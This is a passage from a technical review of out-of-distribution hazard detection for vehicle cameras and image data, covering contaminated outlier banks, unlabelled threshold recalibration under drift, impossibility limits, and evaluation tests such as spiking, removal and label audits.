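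In the same study, Zhang and colleagues report an early example of collapse, in a score that compares an input's distance to a bank of stored outliers with its distance to stored normal images. The score's average AUROC was 99.77% when the bank held known outliers. When the bank held outliers that the detector had collected itself, AUROC fell to 1.82%, so the detector ranked almost every hazard as more normal than the normal images. They blame the empty bank at the start and the wrong entries added later. *AUTO* (2023), which updates the network itself, describes a similar problem, in which normal inputs misjudged as outliers early on confuse later updates.

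*OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an outlier bank of fixed size. Once the bank is full, a new input can enter only by replacing a less unusual one. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the method reached an AUROC of 93.6% on clearly different images, compared with 82.4% for a nearest-neighbour detector. On similar images, the improvement was much smaller, from 80.2% to 82.1%.

Unlike the "OODD-style" detector that Balachandran tested, OODD decides what to store by comparing inputs with a fixed set of normal training features, so wrong entries cannot make further wrong entries more likely. It also keeps the most unusual inputs seen so far, so later hazards can replace normal images stored earlier. The 16.3-point loss that Balachandran reported is therefore good evidence about banks with quotas and feedback, but it does not measure how much OODD would lose.

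When hazards are rare, OODD's bank still stores many normal images. Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested it on a shuffled stream of 10,000 normal images and 100 hazards. Their bank held 2,048 entries for this collection, so hazards could make up at most 5% of it when full. AUROC still settled after some early fluctuation, whichever items they used to start the bank. This may be because the score depends on the fifth-closest entry, so five similar hazards are enough to raise a new hazard's score, however many normal images the bank also holds. In a separate test, detection got worse when they made the bank so large that it accumulated many normal images.

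Some of the same researchers returned to the problem in *TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). They argue that OODD and similar methods largely fail to account for difficult normal images that enter the bank as outliers. Their method learns a text-like description of each presumed outlier, keeps the description away from the average features of the normal categories, and discards it if it remains too close to them.

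### Judging admissions against a frozen reserve

Balachandran's remedy, called WARDEN, sets aside a reserve of normal inputs before deployment and never changes it. Only this reserve and the original scoring function decide what enters the outlier bank. Zhang and Zhang, in *AdaNeg*, had already used fixed evidence in 2024, judging each image by its similarity to a fixed list of words and storing only clear cases. WARDEN adds a statistical limit on wrong admissions:

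1. Compute each input's conformal p-value, $p$, against the reserve.
2. Turn it into a measure of evidence, $e = 0.1\,p^{-0.9}$, which is large when the input looks unlike the reserve.
3. Find the largest number $k$ for which the $k$ strongest inputs in the batch all have $e$ of at least $K/(\delta k)$, where $K$ is the batch size and δ is the allowed share of wrong admissions.
4. Store those $k$ inputs, or none if no $k$ qualifies.

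With 64 inputs per batch, a reserve of 1,500 and δ = 10%, the largest possible value of $e$ is about 72. Admitting one input would require an $e$ of 640, and admitting eight would require 80 for each, so at least nine inputs must qualify together. All nine must score higher than every input in the reserve. A batch without hazards will therefore usually add nothing to the bank, and a lone hazard can never enter it.

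The highest impurity in the main experiments was 11.1% (one wrong entry in nine), whereas impurity in the unprotected outlier bank exceeded 90%. In the repeat with new seeds, impurity exceeded 11.1% in only six runs, all with fewer than ten entries in the bank.

Balachandran credits this result to breaking the feedback loop, but feedback was already weak at 1% contamination, and most of the improvement probably came from removing the quota. Even if it compared inputs with a frozen reserve, a detector that had to store seven per batch would fill its bank with normal inputs.

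The measured impurity was also lower than the theory guarantees. For these settings, Balachandran proves that wrong admissions average at most about 0.62 per batch, whatever the bank contains. When 1% of inputs are hazards, a batch of 64 contains only 0.64 hazards on average, so even if WARDEN stored every hazard, the limit would still allow about half of the bank to be wrong.

WARDEN prevented the collapse but did not improve detection. Its AUROC equals that of the fixed detector because it still ranks inputs by the original score. The bank supplies a second alarm test, and the two tests share the allowed false-alarm rate equally. The second test did not increase the median detection rate. Giving the whole allowance to the original score raised the detection rate by about 11 percentage points, partly because the actual false-alarm rate was then about 10% instead of 6%. For these features,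 a designer could avoid the collapse and catch more hazards by leaving out the bank.

A clean bank does not protect a detector against hazards that look normal. Balachandran moved the features of each outlier towards those of its nearest neighbour in the reserve. Moving them halfway reduced WARDEN's detection rate from 61.5% to 4.1%, although its bank contained no wrong entries. The missed outliers scored too low to enter the bank or raise an alarm.

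### When the reserve is not clean or current

WARDEN relies on a reserve that contains only normal inputs and resembles the normal part of the stream. Balachandran could supply one from labelled test data, but a designer with only an unlabelled pool cannot. WARDEN stores an input only if at most seven of the 1,500 reserve inputs score above it, even when the whole batch qualifies for storage. If the reserve included 15 ladders, they could keep many new ladders out of the bank. They would also raise the alarm threshold, as contamination does in any other reference set.

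An outdated reserve causes the opposite error. Suppose an engineer collects the reserve in clear weather and the vehicle then enters fog. If nine foggy frames in a batch score higher than everything in the reserve, WARDEN will store them as outliers, and the error can repeat because fog lasts for many batches. Balachandran acknowledges that wrong admissions increase when normal inputs change, and proposes a separate correction to the alarm threshold for this case.

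## Correcting the threshold without labels when conditions change

An alarm threshold is right only for conditions like those in its reference set. In Balachandran's tests, detectors with a target false-alarm rate of 10% flagged 19.4% of new normal inputs when their thresholds came from older clean data. The change in conditions was slight, since the older inputs came from the training part of each data set and the new ones from the test part. Some of the excess false alarms may have arisen because Balachandran scaled the features to fit the training part.

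Drift multiplies the false-alarm rate by more when the target rate is lower. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve that widens by 48%. A 10% false-alarm rate would rise to 19.4%, a 1% rate to 5.9%, and a 0.01% rate to 0.61%. With the 0.01% target, the road camera would flag about 220 normal frames an hour instead of four.

Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues (2026) measured a larger change in *When Normality Shifts*. Their synthetic-speech detector learns only from genuine recordings, so genuine speech is the normal input and synthetic speech is the hazard. They set its threshold to give 1% false alarms on a 2019 collection. On a 2021 collection with different source material and audio compression, the detector flagged 20.2% of genuine recordings.

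The same problem occurs in road scenes. Gao, Yan and He (2023), in *ATTA*, added smog to road images and found that leading detectors gave ordinary pixels high out-of-distribution scores because the detectors could not distinguish a change of conditions from an unknown object.

A new reference set of harmless inputs would correct the threshold. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector for images altered to fool a classifier. Heavy pixelation and random noise pushed its false-alarm rate above the 5% target. Resetting the threshold on harmless images from each new condition brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%.

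When a vehicle has just driven into fog, its designer has only an unlabelled stream from the camera. Keeping the old threshold causes too many false alarms, but resetting it on the stream adds any hazards there to the reference set. Balachandran tried adjusting the old scores instead. Shifting them to the new average closed none of the gap, and using the stream to correct both their average and spread closed only about 38% of it.

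### Resetting the threshold on the stream

Some earlier work on resetting the threshold without labels considered drift alone. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, studied image classifiers that output a list of possible labels. A threshold that put the right label on the list for 90% of photographs did so for only 64% of sketches of the same objects. Their method sets a new threshold using the difference in the classifier's confidence between old and new images. It closed most of the gap on several image collections, though they point out that no such method can guarantee in general how often the list will include the right label. Their new images all belonged to known categories. If some had been hazards, the classifier's low confidence on them would have looked like drift.

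Niekurzak and colleagues tested streams that did contain hazards. They mixed synthetic speech at known rates into genuine recordings from the 2019 collection, so conditions hardly changed. A plain reset put the threshold at the 99th percentile of the stream's scores.

They also tried resetting the threshold using the median score and the median absolute deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the median. On clean old data, they recorded how many deviations above the median the correct threshold lay, then placed the new threshold the same number of deviations above the stream's median. Each cell below gives the false-alarm rate, then the detection rate.

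| Synthetic speech in the stream | Plain reset | Ceiling α/ε on detection | Median-based reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.18% / 70.7% | – | 0.89% / 66.7% |
| 1% | 0.52% / 53.0% | 100% | 0.85% / 65.9% |
| 5% | 0.13% / 17.2% | 20% | 0.72% / 62.3% |
| 10% | 0.07% / 9.2% | 10% | 0.58% / 57.1% |
| 25% | 0.05% / 3.6% | 4% | 0.17% / 34.9% |
| 50% | 0.02% / 2.0% | 2% | 0.07% / 4.7% |

From 5% contamination upwards, the plain reset caught very few hazards, though nearly as many as the ceiling allows. The median-based reset lost much less because rare hazards hardly move the median, a property that helps here but was a drawback for Medix. In the earlier Gaussian example with ε = 2% and a 1% target, the median-based reset would miss 28% of hazards, compared with 54.5% for the plain reset and 25% with clean data.

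The median-based reset works only if drift shifts or stretches all the normal scores together. If fog strongly affects a few frames but not the others, the median hardly changes and the threshold stays too low.

On the 2021 recordings, the old threshold detected 74.8% of the synthetic speech but also flagged a fifth of genuine recordings. Both resets brought false alarms back to about 1%, but detection fell to about 1.5%, and a threshold set with labels did no better. The detector's AUROC was still 84.5%, but almost no synthetic recordings scored above the 99th percentile of genuine ones. Niekurzak and colleagues conclude that the model of genuine speech needs updating, as well as the threshold.

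### What unlabelled data can reveal about ε

If designers knew how many hazards a stream contained, they could allow for them when resetting the threshold. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, showed that even unlimited data may not be enough to determine this number.

Suppose 60% of normal images score low, 30% score in the middle and 10% score high. One pool of 10,000 images includes 1,000 images of ladders, and a second pool of the same size includes 1,000 of ladders and 1,000 of grey tarpaulins. Every ladder image scores high, and the tarpaulin images have the same distribution of scores as normal images.

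| | Low | Middling | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 normal images | 5,400 | 2,700 | 900 |
| 1,000 ladders | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| **Pool with ε = 10%** | **5,400** | **2,700** | **1,900** |
| 8,000 normal images | 4,800 | 2,400 | 800 |
| 1,000 ladders | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 tarpaulins | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| **Pool with ε = 20%** | **5,400** | **2,700** | **1,900** |

The totals are identical because half of the hazards in the 20% pool have the same distribution as normal images, so no calculation on these scores can distinguish 10% from 20%. Blanchard and colleagues therefore require that the hazard distribution not be a mixture that includes the normal distribution. Under this condition, which *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) calls irreducibility, only one value of ε fits the data.

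That value is the smallest contamination rate that could explain the pool. For any detector, Blanchard and colleagues prove that

$$\varepsilon \ge 1 - \frac{\text{share of the pool that passes}}{\text{share of normal inputs that pass}}$$

If the detector flags only high scores, 81% of the images in either pool pass, as do 90% of normal images. The bound is therefore 1 − 0.81/0.90, or 10%, which is correct for both pools but misses the tarpaulins.

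Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper bound on ε can hold for all distributions, even when the hazards meet their condition. Suppose tarpaulins look exactly like ordinary road, except that they never resemble one kind of road scene that occurs once in a million frames. They meet the condition, because subtracting any share of the normal distribution from theirs would give that scene a negative probability. But a sample of 10,000 frames will almost certainly not contain that scene, so it cannot reveal the difference.

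Designers cannot generally check the condition on unlabelled data either, as *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) points out. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) proposes other assumptions that make the shares identifiable, but designers still have to justify whichever one they use.

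### The Storey estimate

A simple estimate of ε, which the statistician John Storey published in 2002, uses conformal p-values. If conditions have not changed, a normal input's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of normal inputs have p-values above 0.5. Hazards that score high have small p-values. The number of p-values above 0.5 therefore indicates how many inputs are normal:

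$$\hat\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{\text{number of p-values above } 0.5}{0.5\,n}$$

Suppose a stream of 10,000 frames includes 500 hazards, all with p-values below 0.5. About 4,750 of the 9,500 normal frames have p-values above 0.5, so the estimated share of hazards is 1 − 4,750/5,000, or 5%. If 100 of the hazards look ordinary enough to have p-values above 0.5, the number of frames above 0.5 rises to 4,850 and the estimate falls to 3%.

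This is Blanchard and colleagues' lower bound for a detector that passes the more ordinary half of normal inputs. The Storey estimate therefore tends to be too low when there is no drift and some hazards look ordinary.

Drift changes the estimate too. If fog raises normal scores so that only 45% of normal frames have p-values above 0.5, the count in the original example falls to 4,275 and the estimate rises to 14.5%, because the method counts foggy frames as hazards. Drift that lowers normal scores can reduce the estimate to zero.

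### FlexUOD

Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, combine the scores of several anomaly detectors to estimate a probability distribution over the contamination rate ε. On 22 data sets, setting the threshold from the mean of this distribution improved detection over several alternatives.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *FlexUOD*, developed a method for image collections that uses two scores:

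1. Measure how far each image's features lie from the average of the whole collection. This score works well when outliers are rare.
2. Take the images with unusually high scores as presumed outliers, measure every image's features relative to their average, and score all the images again. This second score works well only when outliers are common, because otherwise most of the presumed outliers are normal.
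3. Rank the images by each score and compute the correlation between the rankings. Use its size, ignoring the sign, as the estimate of ε.

FlexUOD estimates the share of images that are outliers, then flags that share. In an example with 5% outliers, it estimated 5.7%, while two older methods gave 15.2% and 29.4%. With 30% outliers, it estimated 29.1%, while the older methods gave 15.9% and 12.4%. On CIFAR-10, its F1 averaged 0.645 over outlier rates from 1% to 50%, compared with 0.601 for the best of twelve other ways of setting a threshold.

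FlexUOD also uses the estimate to choose which score to rank the images by. On CIFAR-10, this gave an average AUROC of 94.2%, against 88.8% for the best competing methods. Results varied more across factory products. With the better of two sets of features, AUROC was 100% for leather but 58.3% for screws.

The estimate works because the correlation rose almost in proportion to ε on the researchers' images. No theory guarantees this relationship on other images, and it is unlikely to hold at very low outlier rates. Two unrelated rankings of 10,000 images typically have a correlation of about 0.01 by chance, from which FlexUOD would estimate 1% outliers. If one image in a thousand is a hazard, that estimate is ten times the true rate.

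Flagging the estimated share of outliers also gives the designer no control over the false-alarm rate. Even if the estimate is exact, each missed hazard is matched by a false alarm, as with Naive-Trim. With ε = 5% and a miss rate of 30%, the false-alarm rate is 1.6%, regardless of the designer's target.

### Correcting the threshold with an upper bound

Balachandran's method, certified decontaminated calibration (CDC), is meant to keep false alarms within a chosen target despite both drift and contamination. It doesn't try to identify the hazards. Instead, it resets the threshold on the stream and flags a smaller share than the target, as follows:

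1. Take a window of $n$ recent inputs and compute their p-values against the old reference set.
2. Compute the Storey estimate and add a margin of $2\sqrt{\log(2/\eta)/(2n)}$, where η is a small accepted chance of error. The result, $\hat\varepsilon_{\text{up}}$, serves as an upper bound on ε.
3. Reduce the share of the window to flag from α to $\alpha(1-\hat\varepsilon_{\text{up}})$.
4. Subtract a further margin of $\sqrt{\log(2/\eta)/(2n)} + 1/n$, because the window is only a sample of the stream.
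5. Set the threshold so that this share of the window scores above it. Use it for the next batch, then repeat with a fresh window.

The foggy stream has 10,000 frames, including 500 hazards, and a Storey estimate of 14.5%. With η = 5%, the margin in step 2 is 2.7 percentage points, so the upper bound is 17.2%. For a target of 10%, step 3 reduces the share to 8.3% and step 4 to 6.9%, or 691 frames. If all 691 were normal, the false-alarm rate would be 691/9,500, or 7.3%. If they included every hazard, it would be 2.0%.

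The guarantee rests on the same worst case as the α(1−ε) correction of Barber and colleagues, in which every flagged input is normal. CDC puts an estimate in place of the known ε:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{false-alarm rate} \;\le\; \text{share of the stream flagged} \;\le\; \alpha(1-\hat\varepsilon_{\text{up}})$$

If $\hat\varepsilon_{\text{up}}$ is at least ε, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most α, whatever scores the hazards receive. The second inequality can fail because of sampling error, but the margin in step 4 makes this unlikely.

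The upper bound is the weak point because Blanchard and colleagues proved that no such bound can always hold. Balachandran therefore assumes that drift pushes at least as many normal inputs below a p-value of 0.5 as there are hazards above it. In the example, drift pushes 475 normal frames below 0.5, so the assumption holds even if 400 of the 500 hazards look ordinary. Without drift, it holds only if no hazard has a p-value above 0.5.

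A designer can avoid this assumption by choosing a maximum contamination rate in advance. With a maximum of 10%, CDC would flag 7.6% of the window in the example, compared with 6.9% using the Storey estimate. The guarantee then holds as long as the real rate is no more than 10%.

Most of CDC's improvement over a stale threshold comes from using fresh data, because a few hazards in the stream can raise the false-alarm rate only slightly above the target.

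Strict targets need far more data than the example provides. With 10,000 frames, the margin in step 4 alone is 1.4 percentage points, so a detector with a 1% target would never raise an alarm. For the road camera's target of 0.01%, the window would need more than 180 million frames, or over 5,000 hours of recording. A margin designed for rare events could reduce the number of frames needed, but CDC's margin is the same size for every target.

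### How CDC performed

Balachandran tested CDC on 1,695 combinations of data, contamination rate, order of arrival and random seed, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The actual rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%.

In all these combinations, ε was at most 10% and the old threshold gave a false-alarm rate of at least 12%. The drift therefore made normal inputs look more unusual, which tends to raise the Storey estimate. The tests are good evidence for this kind of drift, but they do not cover drift that makes normal inputs look more ordinary.

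In 840 of the combinations, hazards arrived in clusters, which violates the assumption that the inputs in a window are independent. False alarms still averaged 4.1%. Balachandran also derived a margin that would extend the guarantee to dependent inputs. But for a window of 4,000 inputs in blocks of up to 100, the margin is about 40 percentage points, so a detector with a 10% target would never raise an alarm.

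CDC's guarantee covers false alarms but not misses. In the median case, CDC's detection rate was 67% of the rate achieved by a threshold set with labels on the same data. If the labelled threshold caught 60% of hazards, CDC would then catch about 40% and miss about 60%. The median ratio was 78% for images processed by large pre-trained networks and 59% for text.

Removing the margin from the estimate of ε raised the overall median only to 71%. Much of the remaining loss probably comes from the hazards in the window CDC uses for calibration. CDC also flags less of that window than a plain reset would.

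### Two roads that produce the same data

Balachandran also proved a limit on every method that sets a threshold from old clean scores and a new unlabelled stream. The proof compares two situations that produce the same data but require different thresholds. Here is an example with a target of 10% and streams of 10,000 frames.

On the old clean data, 10% of normal frames score above a threshold $t$. Now imagine two roads:

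- On a foggy road, there are no hazards, but the fog has given normal frames more high scores. Of the 10,000 frames, 9,500 score as before, and the other 500 have scores distributed like the old scores above $t$.
- On a clear road, there are 9,500 normal frames that score as before and 500 hazards, whose scores are also distributed like the old normal scores above $t$.

Each stream has 950 + 500 = 1,450 frames above $t$, and the scores have the same distribution in both. A method without labels therefore has no basis for choosing different thresholds on the two roads.

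On the foggy road, all 1,450 frames above $t$ are normal, but the target allows only 1,000 false alarms. The threshold must rise until it flags 1,000 of these frames, or 69%.

With the same threshold on the clear road, the detector also flags 69% of the frames that score above $t$. Hazards and normal frames have the same distribution of scores above $t$, so the detector catches 69% of the hazards, or 345 of the 500. Someone with labels could have left the threshold at $t$ and caught all 500 without exceeding the false-alarm target.

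In general, the highest detection rate that a method can achieve on the clear road, if it keeps to its target on the foggy one, is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon + \alpha(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The table compares this ceiling with CDC's median results for a target of 10%.

| Contamination rate ε | Ceiling | CDC's detection relative to a labelled threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.917 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 0.690 | 0.75 |
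| 10% | 0.526 | 0.54 |

Two of CDC's medians exceed the ceiling because the test hazards did not all look like the tail of the normal data. The ceiling limits what a method can guarantee in the worst case, so a result close to it does not show that CDC is nearly optimal on ordinary hazards. Balachandran makes the same point.

The ceiling falls quickly as the target becomes stricter. With ε = 5% and a target of 1%, the ceiling is 17%. With the road camera's target of 0.01% and one hazard per thousand frames, it is 9%.

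A method can exceed the ceiling only if its false-alarm rate on the foggy road is above the target. If the normal scores follow a bell curve, the median-based reset would catch about 76% of the hazards on the clear road but have a false-alarm rate of 11.1% on the foggy road. That may be a worthwhile trade-off for a vehicle, but the reset does not guarantee that the false-alarm target will be met.

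### When hazards are well separated

The theorem is less restrictive when a designer knows something about how drift and hazards differ. Suppose the 500 hazards all score far above the normal frames, and the designer knows that fog cannot raise a normal score that much. The hazards then form a separate group that the designer can count. Flagging that group and the top 10% of the remaining frames catches every hazard while meeting the false-alarm target.

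This threshold flags 14.5% of the stream. CDC would flag fewer frames because it always flags less than α, so the α/ε ceiling limits it however distinctive the hazards are. If the designer is wrong and the separate group consists of normal frames with headlight glare, flagging it raises the false-alarm rate to 14.5%. The designer cannot tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

The proportion of the image affected may help distinguish a change in conditions from a hazard, since smog usually affects a whole frame, whereas a ladder occupies only part of it. Gao and colleagues judge whether conditions have changed by comparing statistics of the whole image with those from training. If they have, the method adjusts the network's internal scaling before looking for unusual pixels. This improved detection on several road benchmarks, especially those with large changes in conditions.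 But a tarpaulin that fills most of a frame could look like a change in conditions, and a patch of glare could look like an object. Someone has to look at such images and label them.

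## Tests that reveal contamination

Labels can reveal a wrong threshold only if the evaluation uses the threshold the vehicle will use. The two standard metrics, AUROC and FPR95, do not use that threshold.

### What AUROC and FPR95 leave out

In the earlier Gaussian example, hazards in the reference set raised the miss rate from 25% to 80%, but the AUROC stayed at 98.3% because it depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. FPR95 uses a threshold, but the evaluator sets a new one on normal test inputs, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) explains. For the Gaussian detector, this gives a threshold of 1.64 and an FPR95 of 8.8%, regardless of the share of hazards in the reference set.

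Even without contamination, a detector that ranks anomalies well can perform poorly in deployment. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors that monitor agents trained by reinforcement learning. On the benchmark's harder anomalies, a detector could separate anomalous moments from clean ones and still be slow to cross its calibrated threshold.

An evaluation therefore needs the miss rate at the deployed threshold. The engineer freezes the detector and its threshold, tests them on labelled hazards and labelled normal inputs that were not used in training or calibration, and measures the rates of misses and false alarms. Together, the two rates help locate the fault. In the Gaussian example with 5% contamination, the detector missed 80% of hazards and had a false-alarm rate of 0.006% against a target of 1%, so the threshold was too high. When contaminated training had lowered the hazard scores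 and the reference set was clean, the detector missed 91% of hazards with a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%. Lowering that threshold would have reduced misses only by causing many more false alarms.

### Mistakes in the test images

Even with the right threshold, the measured miss rate is wrong if some test images are wrongly labelled as hazards. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the collections that researchers commonly use as hazards for ImageNet-1k. Many showed an object from one of ImageNet-1k's thousand categories.

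| Collection used as hazards | Images showing a normal category |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some categories overlapped. Places has a category for hayfields, for example, and ImageNet-1k has one for hay. Other images contained a normal object by chance, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

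The same effect is much larger in Species than in the BDD-100k test set. With a threshold that passes 95% of normal images, a perfect detector would appear to miss 54% of Species. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that more than 85% of the Species images that one strong detector appeared to miss contained normal objects. They also tested a Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance from the training features and allows for their spread. Removing the images with normal objects lowered its measured miss rate by 33.2 points, compared with 25.6 points for classifier confidence, so the errors had hidden part of the Mahalanobis detector's lead.

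The researchers then built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 categories, and checked every image themselves. They advise reporting results for each category, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. Their best detector, which used the Mahalanobis method, missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals and 84% of doughnuts. On another network, the same method missed every plain black, white or grey image, which a broken or covered camera might produce.

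Later benchmarks corrected some of this. Zhang and colleagues added NINCO to OpenOOD v1.5 but kept SSB-hard and Textures. They also made sure the outliers for training, tuning and testing share no categories. In the previous version, the training and test outliers overlapped, so a detector could do well by learning to recognise the test categories. ImageNet-OOD, another cleaned set, has 31,807 images. *ICONIC-444* (2026) points out that these come from ImageNet-21k, which is used to pretrain many networks, so results on them may be too good.

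The normal images had errors as well. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined 2,597 images that earlier annotators had been unable to assign to any category, out of the 50,000 in the ImageNet-1k validation set. They confirmed that 655 showed something outside the thousand categories. Another 962 showed a normal category, and 980 remained ambiguous. Benchmarks had been using all 2,597 as normal images.

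At a target false-alarm rate of 5%, 655 hazards among 50,000 images have little effect on calibration. If a detector flagged half of them, the true false-alarm rate would be about 4.4%. At a target of 0.1%, the threshold would flag only 50 images, and all 50 could be hazards. The 655 images are also an unusually hard test set. Every combination of classifier and detector missed at least 51% of them, perhaps partly because they were collected in the same way as the normal images and don't differ from them in style.

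### Adding known hazards to the pool

A single invented pool can illustrate what each further test finds. The results below are calculated, not measured, because no source runs all of these tests together.

A fleet of cars sends back 2,000 clips from different drives. Each clip lasts 50 seconds at ten frames a second, so there are a million frames in total. In 20 of the clips, a hazard is in view for five seconds. Ten of these clips show a ladder, six a mattress and four a grey tarpaulin. The pool therefore has 1,000 hazard frames (ε = 0.1%), but the engineer doesn't know this.

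Normal scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as before. Ladders and mattresses have scores centred on 4 with the same spread, and tarpaulins score like ordinary road. For a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the engineer sets the threshold to flag 1,000 frames of the pool. About 594 of these show ladders or mattresses and 406 are normal. The detector misses 25.7% of ladder and mattress frames, compared with 18.1% for a threshold set on clean data. Its false-alarm rate is 0.041%.

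In a spiking test, the engineer adds labelled hazards to the pool at several rates, resets the threshold each time, and measures how often the detector misses other labelled hazards. Both groups of hazards could come from objects placed on a test track, as long as no object appears in both. Bashari and other researchers ran a similar test by deliberately contaminating image collections.

| Known hazards added | Miss rate, invented pool | Miss rate if the pool had been clean |
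|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.7% | 18.1% |
| 0.1% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| 0.5% | 82.8% | 80.0% |
| 1% | 90.7% | 90.0% |
| 2% | 95.2% | 95.0% |

The miss-rate curve climbs steeply from the start, so even one visible hazard per thousand frames would seriously damage this threshold, as expected from the lemma of Bashari and colleagues. With a target of 1%, the curve would start nearly flat.

Spiking measures how sensitive the threshold is, not how many hazards the pool already contains. The engineer sees only the middle column and has no clean pool to compare it with. A clean pool with a few hundred more unusual-looking normal frames could also start at 25.7%, for the same reason that no method could tell the foggy road from the clear one.

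If the pool only sets the threshold, the test needs at most a few hundred labelled frames, because counting each frame a hundred times shifts the threshold as much as a hundred similar frames would. If the pool also trains the detector, the engineer has to retrain it at every contamination rate. Repeating frames is then not enough, because a detector trained on a hundred copies of one ladder learns about only that ladder.

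The choice of hazards also limits the test. Adding tarpaulins would hardly move the threshold, and the detector would miss about 99.9% of them at every contamination rate. An engineer who looked only for a rise in the curve would see a flat line and might call the detector robust.

### Removing one kind of hazard

The opposite test removes one kind of hazard from the pool and checks whether the detector gets better at catching it. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, ran this test after a detector scored an AUROC of 32.6%, well below chance, on scanned documents with memos as the supposed hazard. The training documents included memos, so the detector had learned that memos were normal. Deleting the memos and retraining raised AUROC on memos to 91.1%. The same change raised a nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC from 63.4% to 92.4%.

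The comparison works because it tests memos both with and without memos in the training data. After clean training, AUROC ranged from 81.8% for scientific documents to 91.1% for memos. Comparing memos left in the training data with scientific documents taken out would therefore mix the effect of contamination with a nine-point difference in difficulty. Removing each known kind of hazard in turn avoids this, since each kind then serves both as the one removed and as a control.

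For the camera pool, the controls also help locate the fault. The next table compares a version of the detector that uses the pool only to set its threshold with one that also trains on the pool. Training on ladders or mattresses lowers the average score of that kind of object from 4 to 3. The engineer removes the ladder frames, retrains the detector if necessary, and resets the threshold.

| Use of the pool | Hazard | Miss rate, full pool | Miss rate, ladders removed |
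|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold only | Ladders | 25.7% | 20.3% |
| Threshold only | Mattresses | 25.7% | 20.3% |
| Training and threshold | Ladders | 58.3% | 19.3% |
| Training and threshold | Mattresses | 58.3% | 55.3% |

If the error is in the threshold, it affects every kind of hazard, so removing the ladders from the unlabelled data improves detection of mattresses too. Damage from training is mostly specific to what the detector learned, so removing the ladders greatly improves detection of ladders but barely improves detection of mattresses.

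The test can also show why the detector misses tarpaulins. If they score like road because the detector trained on them, removing them and retraining will raise their scores. If the network's features can't distinguish a tarpaulin from tarmac, the miss rate will be about 99.9% before and after retraining. The difference would then be zero, so the engineer should check both miss rates as well as the difference.

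The main obstacle is finding the ladders in an unlabelled pool. If the search misses half of them, the test will underestimate the damage, and people can't remove a kind of hazard they haven't thought of.

Balachandran also describes a warning sign that does not require retraining the network. An evaluator uses labels to train a simple classifier to separate the suspected category from the normal data. If the classifier separates them almost perfectly, but no detector trained without those labels has an AUROC above 65%, the category was probably in the detector's normal data. On CIFAR images, this rule flagged 18 of 20 deliberately contaminated settings and 1 of 32 clean ones. Among 24 standard benchmark pairs, it flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran considers hard but clean. In the contaminated settings, a whole category had entered the normal data, a much larger share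 than one frame in a thousand.

### Keeping copies on the same side

All these tests need data that the detector has not used. If the engineer splits the million frames at random, nearly identical frames of the same ladder will end up on both sides of the split.

The direction of the resulting error depends on how the detector uses the pool. A detector that treats the pool as normal will appear worse than it would on a new ladder, as PatchCore did in the overlap test on factory products, but one that learns outliers from the pool, as WOODS does, will recognise the copies and appear better than it is.

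Splitting by clip keeps the 50 frames of each ladder together. In a fleet, however, two cars may pass the same ladder an hour apart, so clips from the same place and day should also go on the same side of the split. If the detector stores training images, frames from the same junction on different days may still be too similar, and the engineer should split by site.

If results differ greatly between a split by frame and a split by site, the scores depend on near copies of the test images, and a hazard that recurs in the unlabelled pool could badly degrade the detector. Neither split reveals contamination by itself, because both sides contain the same mixture of normal frames and hazards.

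The split also shows how little evidence the pool contains. Its 500 ladder frames show only ten ladders, so dividing them by event leaves five ladders on each side.

### How many frames to label

The direct way to find out whether a pool contains hazards is to have people look at it. The chance that $n$ random frames contain no hazard is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the number of labels needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one:

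| Contamination rate ε | Random labels needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These numbers are correct only if the labellers recognise every hazard they see. If they overlook one in five, the camera pool needs about 3,750 labels instead of 3,000.

The frames must also be separate random draws. If the 3,000 labelled frames made up six complete clips, the chance of finding a hazard would be only about 6%, because one clip in a hundred contains one. But watching about 280 random clips at normal speed gives a 95% chance and takes just under four hours, slightly less than labelling 3,000 separate frames at five seconds each.

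An audit that finds no hazards only puts an upper bound on the contamination rate ε. After 3,000 clean labels, the engineer can be 95% confident that ε is below about 0.1%. That is low enough for the threshold to be nearly right if the target false-alarm rate is 1%. If the target is 0.01%, however, a contamination rate of 0.1% would limit the detector to catching at most 10% of the hazards. The engineer would need about 30,000 clean labels just to show that ε is no higher than this target.

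A random audit can find any kind of hazard that people recognise, including the tarpaulins, but it finds each kind only in proportion to how common it is. The pool has 200 tarpaulin frames, so labelling 3,000 random frames gives a 45% chance of including one. A 95% chance would require labelling about 15,000.

### Labelling the highest scores

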